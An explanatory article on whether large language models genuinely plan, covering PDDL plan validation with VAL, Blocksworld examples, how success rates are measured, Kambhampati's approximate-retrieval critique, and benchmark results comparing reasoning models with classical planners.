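# Do language models plan, or does the evaluator make it look that way? Plan validation and the success rates of LLM planners

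## What a valid plan is and how a program checks one

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Its traditional tools are classical planners, which are programs that search for a plan using a formal description of the task. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage, also write plans when a user describes a task in words. Some of these plans work, others only look as if they would, and researchers disagree about what the working ones show about LLMs' ability to plan.

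A plan can read well and still fail, as a small example from server maintenance shows. Two servers share traffic divided into units called buckets. Server 1 handles bucket b1, server 2 handles bucket b2, and bucket b3 is waiting. The goal is to have all three buckets on server 1 and server 2 switched off. A plausible plan is to power off server 2, take b2 off it, assign b2 to server 1, and then assign b3 to server 1. The goal needs all four steps and no others. But a server can be powered off only when its load is zero, and server 2 still carries b2 at the first step. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses this task as an example, and its checking program rejects the first step because the load is 1 instead of 0. Moving the power-off to the end makes the plan correct, and the model GPT-4o found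 this version.

Whether language models plan involves two questions. The measurement question is how many of the plans that an evaluator counts as successes would actually work, and how far a lenient evaluator inflates the count. The attribution question is whether a plan that works is evidence that the model reasoned its way to it. Sceptics reply that a correct plan can be a guess assembled from remembered text, which a check then certifies. A strict check can answer the measurement question but not the attribution question, because it examines only the plan and not how the model arrived at it. The programs that do this checking are called validators, though many papers call them verifiers.

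### States, actions and Blocksworld

In the classical setting, a planning task consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function γ, an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states G. Given a state and an action, γ returns the next state, or nothing if the action is not allowed in that state. A plan is a finite sequence of actions. It is *executable* if, starting from s₀, every action is allowed in the state where it is taken. It is *valid* if it is executable and the final state belongs to G. The solver knows everything about the world, actions always have their specified effects, and nothing else changes the state, so a plan cannot fail by chance.

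Planning researchers write tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. They don't list every state, because even twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million of them. A PDDL task has two files (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*). The domain file gives the types of objects, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions. The task file names the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. A state is the set of facts that currently hold, and any fact outside the set counts as false.

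Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true (add effects) or false (delete effects). Blocksworld, a popular test domain, has a table, some blocks and one arm that holds a single block at a time. It needs only four actions. A block is clear when nothing is on it and the arm is not holding it. In the usual encoding, each action's delete effects are exactly its preconditions, so one column can list both.

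| Action | Requires, then deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x is on the table; x is clear; the arm is empty | the arm holds x |
| put down x | the arm holds x | x is on the table; x is clear; the arm is empty |
| stack x on y | the arm holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; the arm is empty |
| unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; the arm is empty | the arm holds x; y is clear |

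### Going through a plan step by step

The standard validator for PDDL plans is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox first developed it for the third International Planning Competition, whose entrants produced several thousand plans, too many to check by hand (*VAL*, 2004).

A language model answers in text, so a parser has to turn the answer into actions before VAL can check it. In PlanBench, a widely used set of planning tests for LLMs, the model is asked to write one action per line and a marker at the end. The benchmark's software then matches each line to a known action and its objects (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022, *PlanBench*). If the software cannot extract a plan from the answer, the task counts as failed.

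The validator begins with the initial state and checks every precondition of the first action. If they all hold, it removes the action's delete effects from the state, adds its add effects, and goes on to the next action. Because deletions come first, a fact that an action both deletes and adds is true afterward. After the last action, the validator checks whether the goal facts hold in the final state. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, define this procedure recursively. An empty plan leads from a state to that same state. A plan that begins with action a leads from s to s′ if s satisfies the preconditions of a and the remaining actions lead from (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a) to s′, where del(a) and add(a) are the delete and add effects of a.

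If a precondition fails, the validator can report the step number and the missing facts. VAL does this only on request; in its simplest mode, it reports only that the plan failed. It can also give repair advice, which lists the conditions that would have to hold but not the actions that might bring them about. The first failure is the useful one to report because, as Kumar and Cohen (2026) explain in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, the state is undefined after an illegal action, so any later "errors" are consequences of the first.

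### A three-block task by hand

Take blocks A, B and C. At the start C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. (Textbooks call this arrangement the Sussman anomaly.) This plan is valid:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; arm empty |
| 1 | unstack C from A | A and B on the table; A and B clear; arm holds C |
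| 2 | put down C | A, B and C on the table, all clear; arm empty |
| 3 | pick up B | A and C on the table; A and C clear; arm holds B |
| 4 | stack B on C | A and C on the table; B on C; A and B clear; arm empty |
| 5 | pick up A | C on the table; B on C; B clear; arm holds A |
| 6 | stack A on B | C on the table; B on C; A on B; A clear; arm empty |

Both goal facts hold after step 6. Now suppose the solver takes the two goals in the order in which the task lists them. It clears A, puts A on B, and then puts B on C. The first two steps are the same as before, and the plan continues like this:

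| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | pick up A | B and C on the table; B and C clear; arm holds A |
| 4 | stack A on B | B and C on the table; A on B; A and C clear; arm empty |
| 5 | pick up B | not allowed, because B is not clear |
| 6 | stack B on C | the validator never gets here |

This second plan arguably reads more naturally than the first. It uses the same six actions and handles the goals one after the other. It fails because achieving the first goal covers the block needed for the second, which a reader can notice only by tracking the state. The validator would report step 5 and the missing fact, "B is clear".

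If the same plan stops after step 4, every action is allowed, so the plan is executable, but it is still invalid because B is not on C. Plans with illegal actions seem to be much more common than executable plans that miss the goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tried six ways of prompting four older models, none of them trained for long reasoning. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an illegal action, and 2.5% to 9% were executable but missed the goal.

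### Why checking is easier than finding

A validator checks a plan in one pass. For each action, it looks up the preconditions and updates the state, so a plan with T actions takes T rounds, however many other states the task has. GPT-5 once produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, and a validator can easily check a plan of that length.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied the problem of deciding whether a task has any valid plan, rather than checking a given one. He used the basic formalism, in which states are sets of plain facts and actions have preconditions and effects like those above. He proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve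 using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that modest memory is enough to decide whether some plan of at most N steps leads from state s to state s′. The procedure tries every state as a possible midpoint and checks, in the same way, whether each half of the plan can be done in at most N/2 steps. It keeps splitting until a single action would have to bridge the gap. It stores only about log N states at any moment, although it may run for an enormous time. For the second part, Bylander showed that planning actions can imitate, step by step, any computation that runs in polynomial memory, so a fast method for all planning tasks would also be a fast method for everything in PSPACE. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Planning*, note that the complexity usually rises by one exponential level when actions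 contain variables, as PDDL actions do.

Checking a plan in one pass is fast relative to the plan's length, but not always relative to the task's size, because even the shortest valid plan may be exponentially long in the size of the task. VAL also accepts tasks with quantities that change continuously, such as the battery charge of the Beagle 2 Mars lander. For these tasks, it has to solve differential equations before it can check a condition.

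Planning can be easy in a particular domain even though Bylander's theorem shows that it is hard in general. In Blocksworld, a planner can unstack everything onto the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up, a method Bylander also mentions. This never takes more than four actions per block, and the valid plan for the three-block task is an example of it. A model that scores high in Blocksworld may have learned this method, so its score does not show that it can handle planning problems that are hard in Bylander's sense.

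### What soundness guarantees

A validator is sound if it never accepts a plan that is invalid under the formal model it works from. If the PDDL file omits the rule that a server must be idle before it powers off, a sound validator will accept the plan from the beginning of this section. The file may also differ from what the solver saw. In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the language models read English descriptions that GPT-5 had written from the PDDL files. The researchers checked these by hand but concede that a translation error may remain, in which case the validator would enforce a rule that the language model never received.

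When a paper calls VAL sound, it is describing how the program is meant to behave, not a theorem about its code. Abdulaziz and Lammich found flawed plans that VAL accepts as correct and correct plans that make it crash. They then defined plan validity in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that their own validator matches the definition. Their validator covers only part of PDDL but runs at a speed comparable to VAL's. The bugs in VAL probably matter little for domains as simple as Blocksworld.

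Soundness concerns only the plans a validator accepts, so a validator that rejected every plan would be sound but useless. A validator that crashes on correct plans, or a parser that cannot read them, lowers the success rate.

### Several figures, one name

Papers use "success rate" for quantities that can lie far apart.

The loosest measure is the *apparent success rate*, the share of plans that an evaluator accepts, where the evaluator may be a human reader or a language model. How much it differs from the true success rate depends largely on the evaluator's *false positive rate*, the share of invalid plans that it accepts. Suppose 25 plans in 100 are valid, and a judge accepts all of those along with 40% of the rest. The apparent rate is then 55%, more than double the true rate. A script that checks only the final state can also accept invalid plans, because a run can reach the goal after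 an illegal step.

The share of executable plans is a stricter measure of whether plans follow the rules, but it doesn't measure whether they reach the goal. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 45% of answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small older model given a plain prompt, were executable and 25% were valid. For GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step first, the two figures were much closer, at 80% and 77.5%. Not all papers use these terms the same way. Kumar and Cohen call a plan "valid" if it breaks no rule, which is what "executable" means above, and "successful" if it also reaches the goal. They had the model DeepSeek V3 find paths between two rooms on a small grid. With instructions alone, 16% of its plans were "valid" in their sense, but none reached the goal, so its success rate was 0%.

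The *validated success rate* is the share of tasks for which a sound validator accepts the submitted plan. Unreadable answers count as failures. Planning competitions report the number of solved tasks instead, and call it coverage. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, which is a validated success rate of 68%.

The success rate also means something different if the solver may try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a validator identifies any success, then k independent attempts solve the task with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.25 and k = 5, that is 76%. Repeated attempts by the same model are not fully independent, so the true gain may well be smaller, and a model that receives the validator's error report may gain in other ways. In either case, the higher rate measures the model and the validator together, so it is not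 comparable with a single-attempt rate, even though every plan counted as a success in either rate is valid.

These rates don't measure how good a valid plan is. *Satisficing* planning accepts any valid plan, while *optimal* planning requires one with the lowest total cost, which means a shortest plan if every action costs the same. Valmeekam and colleagues print a GPT-4 answer that shows the difference. The yellow block was on the orange block, the red block was on the blue block, and the goal was to have orange on red. GPT-4 put yellow on the table, then put red on the table, and finally stacked orange on red. VAL accepts this six-step plan, but four steps would have been enough because red could have stayed on blue.

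Requiring a shortest plan can make a domain harder. In Blocksworld, a valid plan is easy to find with the recipe above, but finding a shortest one is NP-hard, as Bylander notes from earlier work. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Still, 83% of the successful plans that models produced in the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had the minimum length, on tasks whose shortest plans ranged from 2 steps to 63.

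## The case that correct plans are guesses an evaluator certifies

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University with a background in planning algorithms, is the best-known critic of the idea that language models plan. He accepts that models sometimes produce valid plans, but he thinks they produce valid and invalid plans the same way, by recombining remembered text, and that someone who can already tell them apart has to sort them afterwards. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he finds no compelling reason to believe that language models plan or reason in the normal sense of those words.

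### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts of how often each continuation occurred in its training text. He considers GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, roughly a 3001-gram model. Nobody could store the counts for such a model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 50,000^3000 possible contexts, almost none of which has ever occurred. In the slides for a 2024 tutorial, *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, Kambhampati explains that training instead fits a function with about 175 billion parameters. The function has far fewer parameters than the table would have counts, so it has to treat similar contexts alike. This lets the model continue new texts, but it also prevents the model from reliably reproducing its training text.

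This is what he means by *approximate retrieval*. A database returns the record that matches a query exactly, and a search engine returns existing documents that resemble the query. A language model returns a likely continuation, which may not match anything ever written. The same process produces the results people like and call creative and the false ones they call hallucinations.

Kambhampati concludes that a model can learn style from many examples because style is a property of a whole body of text, whereas correctness is a property of the individual answer. A model can learn what a plan looks like from thousands of Blocksworld examples, but whether block B is clear at step 5 depends on the specific task. Readers tend to take good style as a sign of good content, which makes fluent errors hard to spot. In the slides, GPT-4o is given the three-block task from the previous section with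 the added condition that block C must not move. No plan can meet this condition, because A has to move and C is on top of it. GPT-4o answered anyway, and Kambhampati labels its errors as an invented task description, invented physics and an invented goal.

Correct answers can come from memory too, as Kambhampati illustrates with a job interview question. Interviewers may once have learned how a candidate thinks by asking "Why are manhole covers round?", but now the answer mostly shows whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. A language model's training text includes far more of these lists than any candidate has read, and outsiders can't easily find out what else it includes. The web also contains many conclusions that people have worked out from basic facts, so a model can repeat a conclusion without deriving it. Kambhampati concedes that memory and reasoning are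 hard to tell apart in people as well.

### Wedding plans and a clever horse

Many papers nevertheless reported that language models could plan. Kambhampati thinks a good number of them confused planning knowledge with executable plans. Planning requires knowing the available actions and the usual recipes, and also combining them so that the steps don't interfere with each other. His example is a wedding plan. A model can easily list what a wedding needs, such as a venue, invitations and a caterer, but nobody will execute the list as written. An executable plan would have to settle the venue before the date goes on the invitations, and collect the replies before giving the caterer a headcount. The more natural-looking plan in the three-block task also failed because one goal interfered with another.

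Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in the position paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, trace several positive results to tasks with a single subgoal or to forgiving environments, where the solver can recover from a bad step. They also report that models guessed more executable plans once researchers relaxed a domain's rules so that actions no longer interfered with one another. This fits their diagnosis but is weak evidence for it, because more plans are executable under the relaxed rules, and any solver would improve, including one that picks actions at random.

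Kambhampati argues that other successes come from the person typing the prompts. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, was responding to the posture of its questioners, who relaxed when it reached the right number. A person who knows the answer to a planning task can unintentionally steer a model in the same way, by objecting to wrong plans and stopping at the right one. Kambhampati gives that person all the credit. For any experiment with repeated prompts, he asks whether a human or a program writes them, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or merely tell the model to try again.

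In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he made the same objection to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps. The 2024 version applies only to people who prompt a model iteratively. This narrower claim is easier to defend, since a fixed instruction to think step by step contains no information about the answer.

### What the early tests found

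Kambhampati's group began in 2022 with GPT-3, on tasks modelled on those of the International Planning Competition, and later repeated the tests with newer models. The researchers used automatic checks to avoid subjective judgments. On average, about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid. Blocksworld was easier than the other domains, and by 2024 the results on 600 Blocksworld tasks looked like this:

| Model | Valid plans with one solved example in the prompt | Valid plans without an example |
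|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 206 (34%) | 210 (35%) |
| GPT-4o | 170 (28%) | 213 (36%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 138 (23%) | 241 (40%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 (48%) | 356 (59%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 76 (13%) | 205 (34%) |
| Gemini Pro | 68 (11%) | 3 (0.5%) |

Later models do far better on the same tasks. In these results, a solved example lowered the score of every model except Gemini Pro, though it should have helped, and Llama 3 lost nearly two thirds of its successes. A solver that worked from the rules of the domain should not be so easily disrupted by an example. The drop is consistent with retrieval, but trouble with the answer format could produce the same pattern, and it seems a likely reason that Gemini Pro had only three successes without an example.

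### The argument as four premises

Kambhampati's argument, as it applied to these models, comes down to four premises:

1. A language model produces valid and invalid plans by one and the same process.
2. That process is approximate retrieval.
3. Retrieval doesn't guarantee that any particular plan is valid, so someone who can recognise valid plans has to sort them.
4. The credit for a correct plan belongs to whoever does the sorting.

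If all four hold, a correct plan is no evidence that the model planned. The argument also seems to imply that published success rates depend partly on the evaluator.

Valid and invalid plans do come from the same process, but that does little to show that the valid ones are guesses. A pupil who gets seven long divisions right and three wrong has probably used one method for all ten. A classical planner given a faulty PDDL file also produces both kinds of plan with a single algorithm.

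The case then depends on what the process is, and it can't be blind guessing. With four blocks, there are 4 ways to pick up a block, 4 ways to put one down, 12 ways to stack one on another and 12 ways to unstack one from another. That makes 32 possible actions and 32^6 six-step sequences, or about a billion. A guesser that knows the rules and makes only legal moves has at most four options at each step, because an empty arm can take any clear block, and an arm holding a block can put it down or stack it on one of at most three others. That still leaves up to 4,096 six-step sequences. Guessing succeeds more often on shorter tasks, but luck can't plausibly explain why GPT-4 solved a third of the set.

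"Guess" must therefore mean informed retrieval, in which the model draws on remembered text about blocks and on general patterns for stacking things. If so, the model's success should depend on familiar wording. Kambhampati's group tested this by giving the objects and actions misleading names, and GPT-4's success rate fell almost to zero.

The claim needs limits, however. Suppose a model has learned the unstack-and-rebuild recipe for Blocksworld and applies it correctly to an arrangement it has never seen. If that counts as retrieval, so does much of what people call planning. Kambhampati similarly argues that if fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of task, raised the success rate by using solved planning tasks, it would only have turned planning into retrieval. No success rate could count against this view, so evidence has to come from changes that hurt retrieval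 more than planning, such as new names or longer tasks.

A language model can't guarantee that its plans are correct, so anyone who wants to act on one should have it checked. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't make the measured success rate wrong. The 2024 evaluation covered all 600 tasks and counted every failure. GPT-4 had written its 206 valid plans before any check took place, and the check added none. The count would have been accurate even if the model had picked its actions at random.

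An evaluator inflates the success rate only when people run the test badly. If researchers drop the failures, 206 successes out of 600 become 206 out of 206. Uncounted retries and a lenient judge also raise the rate, as the previous section showed. Hints from the evaluator can supply part of the plan, much as Clever Hans's questioners gave away the answers. Researchers can avoid all of these faults, whatever goes on inside the model.

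Credit for a correct plan therefore depends on how the plan was produced. If a person or a program steered the model to its answer, the model deserves at most part of the credit, but an evaluator contributes nothing to a single plan that the model submits without help. Someone could still deny that the model reasoned in that case, but the argument couldn't rest on the evaluator's role.

Kambhampati also doesn't count a shortcut as reasoning unless the solver can establish from first principles that its hunch is correct, and his group found GPT-4 poor at checking its own answers. In their position paper, the group argues that a system that spends a constant time on each token (a word or piece of a word) can't be doing principled reasoning, since some questions need far more work than others. This argument is sound for a yes-or-no answer given in a single token. It is weaker for plans, because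 a longer answer gives the model more computation, and weaker still for models that write thousands of tokens before they answer. Most Blocksworld tasks also don't need much computation if any valid plan will do.

A wrong plan is no more conclusive than a correct one about whether a model can reason. Discussing a paper on how models fail at complex questions, Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* argues that individual failures can't prove that an ability is absent. People who can plan also make mistakes, especially on long tasks. The way success changes with names, length or rules is better evidence than any single plan.

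### Training as a way to absorb the validator

Reasoning models, which write a long intermediate text before they answer, forced Kambhampati to restate his position. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reports that on the same 600 Blocksworld tasks, OpenAI's o1-preview produced 587 valid plans and DeepSeek's R1 produced 582. GPT-4 had solved a third of the tasks, while these models solved at least 97%, and the evaluator played no larger part in the result than before. The paper calls this a clear step up, but also reports that the models still failed on larger Blocksworld tasks and that, on unsolvable tasks, they gave impossible plans with elaborate justifications.

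Their explanation is that the validator is now part of training. R1's developers began with an ordinary language model and a set of questions whose answers a program can check. The model wrote several attempts at each question, each with intermediate text and a marked final answer. The program scored only the final answers, and training then made the successful attempts more likely. The ordinary model had to succeed occasionally, or there would have been nothing to reward. Repeating this procedure many times "compiles" the validator's signal into the model, which then needs fewer tries to solve longer problems. Kambhampati and his co-authors describe this as gradually turning reasoning into retrieval.

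This changes the third premise considerably. The evaluator now does its sorting during training, on other tasks, and the finished model produces its plan unaided. Pupils also learn from marked homework, and their teachers don't get the credit for every later exam. The authors cite a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence consists in shifting the test part of generate-and-test into the generate part. By that standard, this kind of training produces intelligence. It is still disputed whether the model has learned a general procedure or a larger stock of patterns, and in 2025 the authors wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models have moved beyond approximate retrieval.

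### Whether the intermediate text is reasoning

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper from Kambhampati's group for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, advises against reading a reasoning model's intermediate text to find out how it solved a task. The paper argues that this text can help the model whether or not it has a meaning people can read, and that any match between the text and the model's internal computation could be a coincidence.

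Thirty pages of R1's reasoning text are hard to check for errors, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on a task with checkable intermediate steps, finding a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included a log of every step taken by A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps an "open" list of cells it might explore next. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal, adds that cell's neighbours to the list, and moves the cell to a "closed" list. A program can replay a log written by the model and reject it at the first illegal step, much as VAL does with a plan.

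The researchers trained some models on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, which have exactly one route between any two cells, and others on grids with randomly placed walls, which may contain loops. For the "swapped" models, they shuffled the logs so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with the log of an unrelated maze. The second-to-last column gives results on caves carved by a random walk, which none of the models had seen in training.

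| Training mazes | Log in training | Valid plans, same kind of maze | Valid plans, caves | Valid logs among valid plans, same kind of maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | none | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Wilson | correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Wilson | swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Random walls | correct | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

The most striking result is that swapped logs, which had nothing to do with the maze, helped at least as much as correct ones, so the benefit can't have come from their meaning. When the researchers swapped only some of the logs, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share grew, which suggested to them that consistency matters more than correctness.

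The results for correct logs are less damaging than the researchers suggest. They report a pronounced lack of correlation between valid plans and valid logs, because a reliable link would put the last column at 100%. But the replay program also rejects any log whose path differs from the submitted plan, so an invalid plan can almost never have a valid log. Valid logs therefore accompany 97.7% of valid plans and practically no invalid ones, which is a close link. The link weakens on harder mazes. In a separate test with fewer training examples, 88% of valid plans came with a valid log on mazes as hard as those in training, compared with 52% on the hardest mazes, of which the model solved only 16%.

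Further training that rewarded only correct paths, as with R1, weakened the link between valid plans and valid logs in one of the two models. The random-wall model trained on correct logs went from 56% to 89% valid plans, but the share of those plans with valid logs fell from 81% to 43%. Both figures rose slightly for the Wilson model. Log length was not a reliable measure of the model's effort either. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson model almost always wrote longer logs for harder tasks (a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of the true A\* log), but on random-wall mazes the correlation was 0.02.

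So the text isn't necessarily a record of how the model found the path. The swapped model must still be working out paths somewhere outside the log, rather than only retrieving them, because it solved 83% of new Wilson mazes and there are vastly more such mazes than the 500,000 in training. But it didn't learn a general method for finding paths, since it solved only 12% of the caves. The researchers also trained these small models to imitate a search log, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to large models, although the team saw largely the same pattern when it fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters.

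Other groups have reported similar evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. In a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models, between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal causal impact on the answer, though the other 40% to 70% had more.

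*State over Tokens* (2025) suggests what that work might be. A language model starts a fresh computation for each token, so the tokens already written carry a process from one computation to the next. They can do this even if reading them as English is misleading. This account keeps the group's warning against reading the text literally but allows that there may be a real computation behind it. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) grants that training teaches models to imitate the format of reasoning, and that they don't understand anything in the demanding sense of having mental states, but it still counts the imitation as reasoning. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as reasoning, which maze experiments can't settle.

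### Kambhampati's position in 2026

By July 2026, Kambhampati was placing approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He told Quanta Magazine that intermediate text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful. He thinks reasoning models mostly learn what the steps of an algorithm look like, not the algorithm itself. This works up to a certain length, which newer models have extended. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and says that the company's model reasons as a human would. As evidence he cited the published chain of thought behind the model's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, but OpenAI had published a rewritten summary rather than the original. If Kambhampati is right about intermediate text, even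 the original would not have shown whether the model reasons as a human would.

The solution itself, from May 2026, is a bigger problem for him. According to PPC Land's *Large language models lack true reasoning capabilities researchers argue*, he wrote in April 2025 that true discoveries require going beyond humanity's "knowledge closure", and that neither ordinary language models nor reasoning models could do this. If the closure is what people have already written down, the unit distance result refutes his claim. If it also includes everything that follows logically from what people know, then it contains every mathematical proof. His claim then survives, but it doesn't rule out a model finding a proof or plan that nobody had found before.

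## The case that current models do plan

Newer models' results make it harder to believe that LLMs solve planning tasks by retrieving plans that happen to work. It was reasonable to suspect this when GPT-4 solved about a third of the small Blocksworld tasks in Kambhampati's tests. Corrêa and colleagues, who work on classical planning, later gave several generations of models a set of competition tasks, some with hundreds of objects, and compared the models with three classical planners. The best model solved slightly more tasks than the best planner.

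### How the benchmark works

The tasks belong to eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in all, so no model could have seen the solutions in training. The last column gives the longest plan found by LAMA, one of the classical planners.

| Domain | What a plan has to do | Largest task | Longest LAMA plan |
|---|---|---|---|
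| Blocksworld | restack blocks | 477 blocks | 1,194 steps |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 284 children | 252 steps |
| Floortile | have robots paint a pattern on a floor | 899 tiles | 62 steps |
| Miconic | take lift passengers to their floors | 470 passengers | 1,438 steps |
| Rovers | collect samples and images with planetary rovers and send back the data | 29 rovers | 1,194 steps |
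| Sokoban | push boxes onto goal squares | 78 boxes | 860 steps |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 474 spanners | 21 steps |
| Transport | deliver packages by vehicle | 49 vehicles | 212 steps |

Each prompt contained the PDDL domain file and task file, followed by one solved task from each of two other domains. It also included a short checklist with instructions to use only the domain's actions and to put a valid plan between two markers. The models had no tools, so they couldn't write and run a search program. They had one attempt per task, and the researchers repeated a request only after a network problem or a rate-limit error. VAL then checked each plan.

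The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. LAMA estimates how far each state is from the goal and explores the most promising states first. It bases this estimate partly on landmarks, which are facts that every valid plan must make true at some point. LAMA first searches greedily for any valid plan, then uses the remaining time to look for a shorter one.

### From no solved tasks to 245

On the ordinary task descriptions, with their meaningful names, the results were:

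| Solver | Tasks solved (of 360) | Validated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 57% |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 68% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is too small to show that it is the better planner. A second run might change its total by several tasks, and a different mix of domains could reverse the order. But the result does show that the model performs about as well as the best classical planner on this set, which was not true of GPT-4.

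The tested versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 date from April and August 2025, so the jump from 20 tasks to 205 took less than four months. Part of the jump comes from GPT-5 being a reasoning model, which GPT-4.1 is not. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared models with and without extra reasoning on 93 tasks from older competitions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.1% without extended thinking and 63.4% with it, while Gemini 2 Flash went from 23.7% to 35.5%. OpenAI's o1 also reached 63.4%. The classical planning system Fast Downward, running a version of LAMA, solved 91 of the 93 tasks, so the reasoning models of early 2025 were still well behind it.

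Corrêa and colleagues found that the models beat the planners in Childsnack and Spanner but lost to them in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. Spanner can trap planners like LAMA because its paths run one way and each spanner works only once. An agent that walks past a spanner it needs can never finish. LAMA's distance estimates ignore delete effects, so they treat a used spanner as still usable. The longest plan LAMA found for Spanner had only 21 steps, so it probably solved only the smaller tasks. A language model only has to make the agent pick up every spanner on the way. Childsnack has a similar trap, because gluten-free ingredients can run out if they go to children who can eat anything.

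Sokoban is different because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a single push into a corner can make the task unsolvable. No simple method works for every layout, and a solver usually has to try alternatives and backtrack. Miconic can be solved by fetching the passengers one at a time, with at most four actions for each. With 470 passengers, that is up to 1,880 actions, and the models' trouble there probably has more to do with length than with finding a strategy. The models seem to do best where general knowledge of the domain can replace search. Sceptics could cite this pattern too, since Kambhampati has always granted that models have planning knowledge.

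Still, a model that knows a recipe also has to carry it out correctly over a thousand steps. GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 steps is longer than any plan LAMA found on the benchmark. If a model made an illegal move in 1% of its steps, independently of the others, its chance of writing 1,729 legal steps in a row would be about 3 in 100 million. To have an even chance, it would have to make an illegal move only about once in 2,500 steps. A solver that reliable has to keep track of the relevant parts of the state, either in its intermediate text or in its internal computation.

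### Why the validator can't explain the score

Unless VAL has bugs, the evaluation did not inflate Gemini 3.1 Pro's 68% success rate on the benchmark. VAL checked each plan only after the model had finished, the researchers never gave the model VAL's error reports, and the success rate includes all 360 tasks.

Whether the model or the validator deserves credit for the plans is harder to settle. Kambhampati can accept all 245 plans as valid and still argue that training has built the validator's signal into the model. But the training can't have contained the solutions to these particular tasks, so whatever the model absorbed must carry over to new arrangements and larger numbers of objects. For someone who wants to know whether a model can plan in a familiar domain, that is most of what "plan" needs to mean. Sceptics also want the solver to derive its method from the rules.

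### How close the plans come to the shortest

The result can be played down because any valid plan counts, however wasteful. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares plans by Gemini 3 Pro with the shortest possible ones. It uses only Blocksworld and checks validity with VAL.

They generated tasks whose shortest plan length they could calculate. A few target blocks are buried in different towers and have to end up in one new tower. Every block on top of a target has to move to the table, which takes two actions. Every target except the bottom one then has to move onto the new tower, which takes another two. With T as the set of target blocks and depth(b) as the number of blocks on top of b, the shortest length is

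C\* = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1), where the sum runs over all b in T.

In one of the easier tasks, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan has C\* = 2 · (7 + 3) + 2 · 1 = 22 steps. Gemini 3 Pro found a valid plan of that length. The researchers measure the extra steps in a valid plan of length L as an *optimality gap*, (L − C\*)/C\*. A plan of 33 steps for this task would have a gap of 50%.

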